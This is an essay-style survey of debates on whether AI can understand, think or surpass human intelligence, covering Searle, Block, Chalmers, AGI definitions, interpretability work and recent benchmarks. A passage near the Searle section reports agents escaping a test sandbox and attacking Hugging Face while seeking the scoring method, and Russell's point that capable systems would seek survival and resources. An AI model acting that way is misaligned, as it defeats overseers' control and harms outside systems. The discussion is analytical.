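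Some systems also go through the cycle of theory, experiment and new data that Felin and Holweg consider distinctively human. In 2009 a robot called Adam proposed which yeast genes were responsible for certain enzymes and ran experiments to check. In 2025 the non-profit organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a group of language-model agents that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reading the literature, Robin suggested that helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear debris might treat the disease. It proposed drugs, people tested them on cells, and Robin analysed the results. It then suggested an experiment to find out how the most promising drug worked, and more drugs to test. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

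Robin's idea was a modest step from existing research, and people chose the disease and did the laboratory work. Felin and Holweg could answer that formulating the right problem, as the Wrights did, takes a higher form of intelligence than solving it. Robin doesn't refute that, but it did propose a cause, request data that did not yet exist and change its plans in response to that data, so AI is no longer limited to extrapolating from the past.

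*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* takes Felin and Holweg to be arguing that AI models are "inherently incapable" of forming such theories. They do write of "structural limits", but they say in a footnote that they are discussing past and present AI and that future systems might replicate these forms of human reasoning. Their argument is therefore a useful criticism of models that only predict text, but it doesn't identify anything that computers can never have.

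### A goal for general intelligence

The philosopher Tim Crane claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could turn to any kind of problem, is impossible in principle. Kurier's *Kann KI denken?* reports on a January 2026 debate about AGI between Crane and Simon Rippon, both of the Central European University. Crane argued that a computer program always needs a defined goal, and that general intelligence has no such goal because it can't be reduced to any single task. He concluded that there can be no program for it.

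Rippon replied that developers now train these systems by reinforcement learning instead of programming them step by step. Developers don't need an exact definition of intelligence for this, as long as they can recognise intelligent behaviour.

Crane could point out that reinforcement learning also has a precisely defined goal, getting a high score. But a system can develop abilities that the goal shaping it doesn't describe, as next-token prediction and evolution both show. Crane's argument needs the further premise that a system can be generally intelligent only if its program specifies general intelligence as the goal, and these examples make that hard to believe.

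Rippon's answer has a weakness too, because people disagree about what they recognise. Quillette's *Terminators and Parrots* (2025) agrees that we can recognise intelligent behaviour but not define it. It looks for behaviour that is goal-directed, volitional and based on rational planning across many subjects, and denies that current systems can handle ordinary reasoning or complex planning. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the opposite view, from a commentary in *Nature* in which two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist argue that AI is already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. The problem Block raised about judges also applies, because a system trained to produce whatever people recognise as intelligent may become good at seeming intelligent.

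In *The Myth of Artificial General Intelligence*, a summary of a talk, Crane also concludes that intelligence is, in a sense, not a real psychological category. If that is right, people don't have intelligence either, so it can't be what separates them from computers. A machine could still understand bridges as an engineer does, even if there were no such thing as general intelligence.

### Does understanding have to be felt?

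The philosopher Galen Strawson described two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom knows the language. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ because only one understands the words. This suggests that understanding is a kind of experience. If so, and if computers have no experiences, they don't understand anything, however well they answer questions.

Block (1995) distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". *Phenomenal consciousness* is felt experience, such as tasting coffee or hearing a sentence make sense. *Access consciousness* means that information is available for use in reasoning, speech and action. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, uses this distinction to argue that human understanding mostly doesn't depend on consciousness, and that where it does, access consciousness is enough. A machine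 could have access consciousness even if it felt nothing.

The simplest evidence for his view is that an engineer still understands bridges during dreamless sleep. We say she understands them because of what she could do if she woke up, not because of anything she is experiencing.

Experiments on people who are awake also find signs of comprehension without attention. In 1973 the psychologist Donald MacKay played people ambiguous sentences in one ear, such as one about throwing stones towards a bank, and a word such as "river" or "money" in the other. They ignored the word and usually couldn't report it, but it still influenced which meaning they gave the sentence. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others asked people whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before showing it, they flashed another number too briefly to be seen. People answered faster when both numbers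 were on the same side of five, so their brains had apparently taken in what the hidden number meant.

These effects are small, and unconscious processing seems to have limits. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with sequences of sounds. Even in sleep or a coma, the brain can predict the next sound from the one just before it. But predicting from the pattern of the whole sequence, such as four identical sounds followed by a different one, depends on consciousness.

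Everyone in these examples is capable of consciousness. Searle held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could become conscious, and he could say that the sleeping engineer's understanding meets this condition. So the examples show that a person can understand something without feeling it at the time, but they don't show that a being that never felt anything could understand.

Consciousness isn't enough for understanding either. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone who consciously and deliberately copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. Krzanowski thinks the missing element is a commitment to claims that can be right or wrong for the copier himself. If so, proving that a chatbot was conscious would not show whether it understood its own report on the bridge.

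### A workspace inside Claude

According to *global workspace theory*, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel and without awareness. A little of their information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available for speech, reasoning and planning. Bernard Baars, and later Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux, developed the theory, which is mainly about this access to information. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that something similar had developed in the company's language models.

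Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for information that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. A small change to the activations in a middle layer passes through the later layers and changes how likely the model is to produce each token, now or further on. They measured this effect throughout 1,000 texts and took the average, which separates what a model is generally disposed to say from what it happens to say in one context. The result for each layer is a table of numbers, J. Leaving out some rescaling, they then calculate

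scores = W × J × h

where h is the list of activations and W is the table that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The tokens with the highest scores name what the model is ready to talk about. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the J-lens and the part of the activations that it picks out the J-space. Dehaene and colleagues put its share at less than 10% of the variation in any layer.

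Claude could use information in the J-space for reasoning as well as speech. When Claude had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 internally, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. When Claude had to identify an animal as an ant before saying how many legs it has, replacing "ant" with "spider" in the J-space changed the answer from 6 to 8.

In another experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said that the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and named the franc as the old currency. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Similarly, removing the strongest contents of the J-space left most routine abilities intact but made Claude worse at tasks that needed flexible reasoning.

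This resembles the difference between what people do deliberately and what they do automatically. Changing one internal state changed several related answers in a sensible way, which is relevant to understanding as a grasp of connections. This is better evidence than a model's claim to understand. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an openly available model. However, Anthropic was studying its own product and invited the experts whose commentaries it published.

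In their part of the commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that language models contain some information with this special status, but they are less sure that it forms a single workspace. The J-lens selects states that affect future words, so it would tend to find them even if each worked through a separate mechanism. It also misses concepts that take more than one token to name, and it shows which concepts are present, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge these last two limits. They also say that the model lacks some of the structure that the brain has according to the theory, such as clearly separate processors and signals that loop back to them.

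None of this shows that Claude feels anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. Dehaene and Naccache think that becoming conscious of something is the same as it entering the workspace, so they regard the results as evidence of some of the ingredients of consciousness. But they add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, and probably no sense of being the same self over time. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain about felt experience. Global workspace theory was designed to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others, so it may leave out conditions that every living brain meets and a computer doesn't, perhaps including being alive.

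If understanding requires only access, the results from Claude count against the claim that computers can't have it. If it requires felt experience, nobody yet knows how to tell whether a computer understands. Someone who insists on felt experience also has to explain what it contributes. Hills's list of six abilities includes no feelings, and an engineer who had all six but felt nothing on grasping the explanation could still tell the city why its bridge was failing.

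## Can AI surpass human thought without understanding?

In 1951 Turing warned that if a machine could think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". Wilks (2019) quotes the warning in a lecture on the dangers of AI. Turing added that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still switch the machine off.

Turing's warning assumes that the machine thinks. Many people who now expect AI to surpass humans don't assume this, and they can mean quite different things by "surpass". Suppose a system predicts which of a city's bridges will fail, and is right more often than the engineers. Someone who says it has surpassed them could mean that

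- it does this task better than they do,
- it understands bridges better than they do, or
- the city should follow its judgement instead of theirs.

A record of correct predictions is enough to show that the system does the task better than the engineers. A behavioural definition of intelligence is based only on performance, so anyone who accepts one can also call the system more intelligent than the engineers, at least about failing bridges. But the record is only weak evidence that the system understands bridges better, because correct predictions don't test most of the abilities on Hills's list, such as explaining a failure or spotting the same cause in a different structure.

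The system's forecasting record also doesn't show that the city should do what it recommends. Engineers might accept its estimate that a bridge has a 2% chance of collapsing this summer and still reject its advice on whether to close it. Whether to close the bridge depends on how much delay and expense people should accept to avoid the risk, and no forecast can settle that.

### Definitions of superintelligence and AGI

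In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on the machine producing good designs, but not on how it produces them.

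In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people at almost everything, including science and social skills. He explicitly left open how it works and whether it is conscious. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he thought a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about things, but said this seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns.

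Definitions of AGI have moved in the same direction. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists many of them, beginning with Mark Gubrud's from 1997. He required AGI to rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", which is partly a condition on a system's internal workings. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reject such conditions because today's networks succeed without learning as people do. They define AGI by "capabilities, not processes", so it doesn't have to think or understand in a human-like way.

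Morris and colleagues rate a system by how well it does compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Their examples of narrow systems, which do one kind of task, show how the levels work:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | The voice assistant Siri |
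| Expert | 90th percentile or above | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile or above | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | The chess program Stockfish |

To be an AGI at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It only has to be able to do these tasks, even if nobody uses it for them. A superhuman AGI is a superintelligence. Morris and colleagues leave out inner processes for now, but say in a footnote that research on how networks work may one day provide measures that matter to future definitions.

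*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on how a system gets its results. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from a standard theory of human intelligence and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

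Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can use a system's strengths to hide its weaknesses. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may reread an enormous amount of text each time it answers. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say these create an illusion of general ability. Rereading can replace memory in an hour's work, but they argue that it breaks down when a task takes days or weeks. Their definition is still behavioural, because they detect missing abilities by giving the system tasks, though they choose tasks that make workarounds harder.

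They also warn against relying on the total, because a system could score 90% while forgetting everything it had been told. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a different gap in the definition, which doesn't say whether performing well when prompted is enough.

Other recent work also focuses on performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on Morris and colleagues' levels with a framework for comparing AI and human cognitive abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress as an increase in Legg and Hutter's score, which depends only on an agent's actions. OpenAI's charter instead requires AGI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues object to defining AGI by its economic value, because the iPhone has earned billions of dollars but isn't generally intelligent.

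### Chalmers on the consequences of superintelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea into an explicit argument. He calls a machine AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
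2. If there is such AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each step assumes that no war, ban, lack of motivation or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their capacities. Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean within decades. He doubted that human-level AI would arrive within thirty years but thought it more likely than not by 2100. He doesn't count speed alone as intelligence, so a machine that thought exactly like an engineer but a thousand times faster would be no more intelligent than the engineer.

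For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to copy what it does. The arguments of Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus don't worry him much here because, even if they were right about ordinary computers, people might build another kind of artificial system that uses whatever the brain uses.

Searle and Block hold that a system could copy human behaviour and still lack understanding or intelligence. Chalmers thinks they are wrong about a system that also copies the brain's internal organisation, but his argument doesn't depend on this. He stipulates that "intelligence" means behaviour and dispositions to behave, and says that a system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was truly intelligent.

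Block's lookup-table machine doesn't refute this stipulation, because Chalmers wants to predict AI's effects, not define intelligence. A cure for a disease would have much the same effect on patients however a machine had found it.

Understanding could still matter as a *cause* of the behaviour. Block's table is too large to build, so any real system that surpassed scientists would need a compact way to solve new problems. Perhaps only systems that grasp how things are connected can do this across many subjects. Chalmers's stipulation leaves that possibility open. He can say what would follow if machines with superintelligent behaviour existed, but not whether anyone could build one that lacked understanding.

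Another difficulty is that he assumes a single measure of intelligence can rank different systems. He recognises this and leaves it for later in his article. Systems that outdo every mathematician but fail to keep track of a week's work don't fit easily between "average human" and "most intelligent human".

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) argues that he is wrong. Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, but he notes that people also use the word loosely for any accelerating technological change with unpredictable results. Altman's remark is much easier to defend in the loose sense.

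### Searle on machines without motives

Searle reviewed Bostrom's book in 2014. He accepted that computers without minds could fly planes and win at chess, but argued that fear of a malicious superintelligence makes sense only if the malice is real, which requires consciousness. He wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In his view, a person could program robots to kill, but computers could not decide to destroy humanity based on their own beliefs and desires, because they have none.

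The usual reply is that a machine can do harm without malice. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). In 2012, faulty code made millions of automatic trades and lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, likewise argues that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour.

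MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains how a goal that people chose could lead to harm. A system that pursues a goal as efficiently as possible may push anything left out of the goal to an extreme. If the city told a system to minimise bridge collapses and said nothing about traffic or ambulances, the system could score best by closing every bridge. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system would favour its own survival and gather resources, because both help with almost any task.

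Searle could accept all this as an account of badly designed tools, because his claim was about machines acting "on their own". Häggström disputes that claim in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*. Searle had admitted that a computer might in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström says such a computer would need something that functioned as desires do, which he calls "z-desires" (the z stands for "zombie"). Since a person can form a new desire to wipe out humanity, a computer copy of that person can form a z-desire to do so, and will act in the same way.

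Chess programs are a less exotic example. Many of them adjust how they value positions by playing against themselves. A program might come to highly value having both rooks on the same line of squares, and start moving them there, although no programmer told it to. Häggström would say that it has formed a z-desire about its rooks. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, even though Searle denied that it really *played* chess, because it wasn't conscious of doing so.

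Something similar happened outside a game in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from their sealed environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The research organisation METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, which was not part of their assignment. Searle could call this a z-motive, since it doesn't prove that the agents were conscious, but the distinction between a motive and a z-motive made no difference to whether they got in.

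Searle's argument is therefore little reassurance about what machines will do. If he is right that they have no minds, that changes how people should judge them. Blaming the agents for the attack would make no sense, and, as MIRI notes, a machine's own happiness would have to count only if the machine were conscious.

### Lovelace's objection

A machine that surpassed human thought would presumably have ideas of its own. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed but never finished, could not originate anything and could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

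In 1950, Turing discussed Ada Lovelace's remark about what machines cannot do. He pointed out that she was describing the machine she knew, which gave her no reason to think every later machine would have the same limit. To the objection that a machine can never do anything really new, he replied by asking how anyone can be sure that their own original work did not simply grow from what they had been taught. To the objection that a machine can never surprise us, he replied that machines often surprised him, since people can know a machine's rules without foreseeing all their consequences. He expected that a machine that learned would often do things its teacher could not explain.

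Surprise is a low standard for originality, since the roll of a die can also be surprising. Turing's other reply is better because he asks critics to name what human discovery involves beyond training and general principles. A critic could answer that a discoverer also recognises why a result matters. Results from 2026 can be used to test both sides' claims.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best AI model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared that the test could no longer distinguish the best models, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4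 (v2)*, 2026). Even so, the improvement is far too large for the corrections to explain. It shows that a model can solve problems that would challenge specialists, but the people who set the problems already knew the answers, so it is a weak test of Lovelace's objection.

Open problems are a better test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, along with 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians can hardly have checked many of them within a day.

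A successful check in Lean is very strong evidence that a proof is valid. But people still have to check that the Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim, that nobody has proved it before, and that it is worth proving. It would also help to know how many attempts it took to produce the 722 manuscripts, and whether people or the model chose the problems. If even a few of the new proofs hold up, the model has done something nobody knew how to order it to do, which would refute Lovelace's claim as she stated it. The critic's question about recognising why a result matters would remain open.

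In science it can be harder to tell who originated what. On 23 September, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) that Anthropic was crediting Claude with part of a biological discovery. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the enzyme system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times covered the dispute in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

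Claude made a real contribution if it drew a conclusion the group had missed, as a colleague might after reading their notes. If it only returned what the group had told it, the discovery was theirs. To tell which happened, one would have to compare what the group gave Claude with what Claude produced. Turing's point that all original work builds on teaching doesn't help Anthropic here, because human scientists also have to credit the findings they use.

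### Has AI already reached human-level intelligence?

In their February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

Their university's account, by Erika Johnson, explains that they look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single test:

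- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They say that the best language models already meet the first two levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, which very few people reach. They also call it dogmatic to keep predicting that AI will fail at whatever lies just beyond its latest success.

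That complaint is fair against critics who raise the standard after every result, but not against Hendrycks and colleagues, who published their list of ten abilities four months earlier. By their standard, GPT-5 was a long way from AGI, mainly because of weaknesses that olympiad problems don't test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the same point about strong claims that AI has reached AGI. If the comparison is with a well-educated adult, a system has to match that person across the full range of abilities, and excellent results in some subjects don't make up for missing abilities.

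The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the *Nature* commentary slips from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. This matters because "AGI" now has several definitions. A model could show considerable general intelligence, in the ordinary sense of handling many kinds of problem, and still be unable to do most people's jobs. The post's main complaint is with the question itself, which is understandable because Chen, Belkin and colleagues and their critics agree about much of what current models can do but disagree about how much of it a system needs before the term applies.

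Another objection is that the commentary compares people and language models only by their outputs, even though we designed and trained the models and know the principles behind them. But we can know how a network was trained without knowing what method it learned. The objection is more persuasive as a point about evidence. We know from long experience what else a person who can solve PhD-level problems can do, and we have no such experience with machines.

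A test by the ARC Prize Foundation shows that it can even be unclear which system is being judged. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out by trial and error, and people can solve all of them. The foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

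The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models, since it doesn't depend on one company's software. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. Both can be right. With OpenAI's software, the model can solve almost all the games, and a behavioural definition gives no reason to judge the model alone, just as nobody objects when an engineer uses a notebook. But anyone who wants to know what the model itself has learned needs to know how much the software contributed. By the standards of Hendrycks and colleagues, the software might be another contortion that makes up for poor memory.

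The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, disputes that Astra is AGI.

### Where understanding makes a practical difference

A city that only wants its bridges to stay up might not care whether its inspection system understands them. It has a reason to care if some bridges are unlike those in the system's training data. Suppose these are the rates at which the system and the engineers correctly predict whether a bridge will fail:

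| | Ordinary bridges | Unusual bridges |
|---|---|---|
| System | 95% | 60% |
| Engineers | 90% | 80% |

If one bridge in ten is unusual, the system is right 91.5% of the time and the engineers 89%. The system does better overall, but the city would be wrong to trust it about unusual bridges. If a change in climate or materials made half the bridges unusual, the system would be right 77.5% of the time and the engineers 85%.

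The city could discover this by testing the system on unusual bridges, without asking whether it understands anything. But nobody can test every kind of case, and the most dangerous ones may be those nobody thought of. Evidence that the system represents how heat, bearings and girders affect one another would give some reason to trust it in untested cases. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly but had no consistent law of gravity shows why a good record isn't enough.

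Another reason is that mathematicians want proofs to explain why theorems are true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians accepted the result but were disappointed, because the proof didn't help them see why it was true. A Lean proof from an AI model might similarly convince everyone that a theorem is true without improving anyone's understanding of it.

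No program can check an explanation of why a bridge is failing the way Lean checks a proof, but an engineer can inspect the bearing, whether or not the system understands bearings. For this, the explanation only needs to include claims she can test. If she also wants to know whether to trust the system's next prediction, the explanation has to describe what this prediction was based on. A convincing explanation may not do that, because language models can work out a sum one way and then give the textbook method as their explanation.

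Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. An engineer who signs a report can be asked for her reasons and can lose her licence if she was careless. A chatbot has no licence and, if Searle is right, no reasons of its own. Even perfect understanding of bridges would not give a machine the authority to decide how much risk the city should run. So the responsibility stays with people, such as the mayor or the company that sold the system.

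This becomes harder to manage as the systems improve. The mayor can fairly take responsibility for advice that she or her engineers can assess. If the system is usually right for reasons none of them can follow, she has to choose between overruling a system that forecasts better than they do and signing an order she can't explain to the people whose road she is closing.
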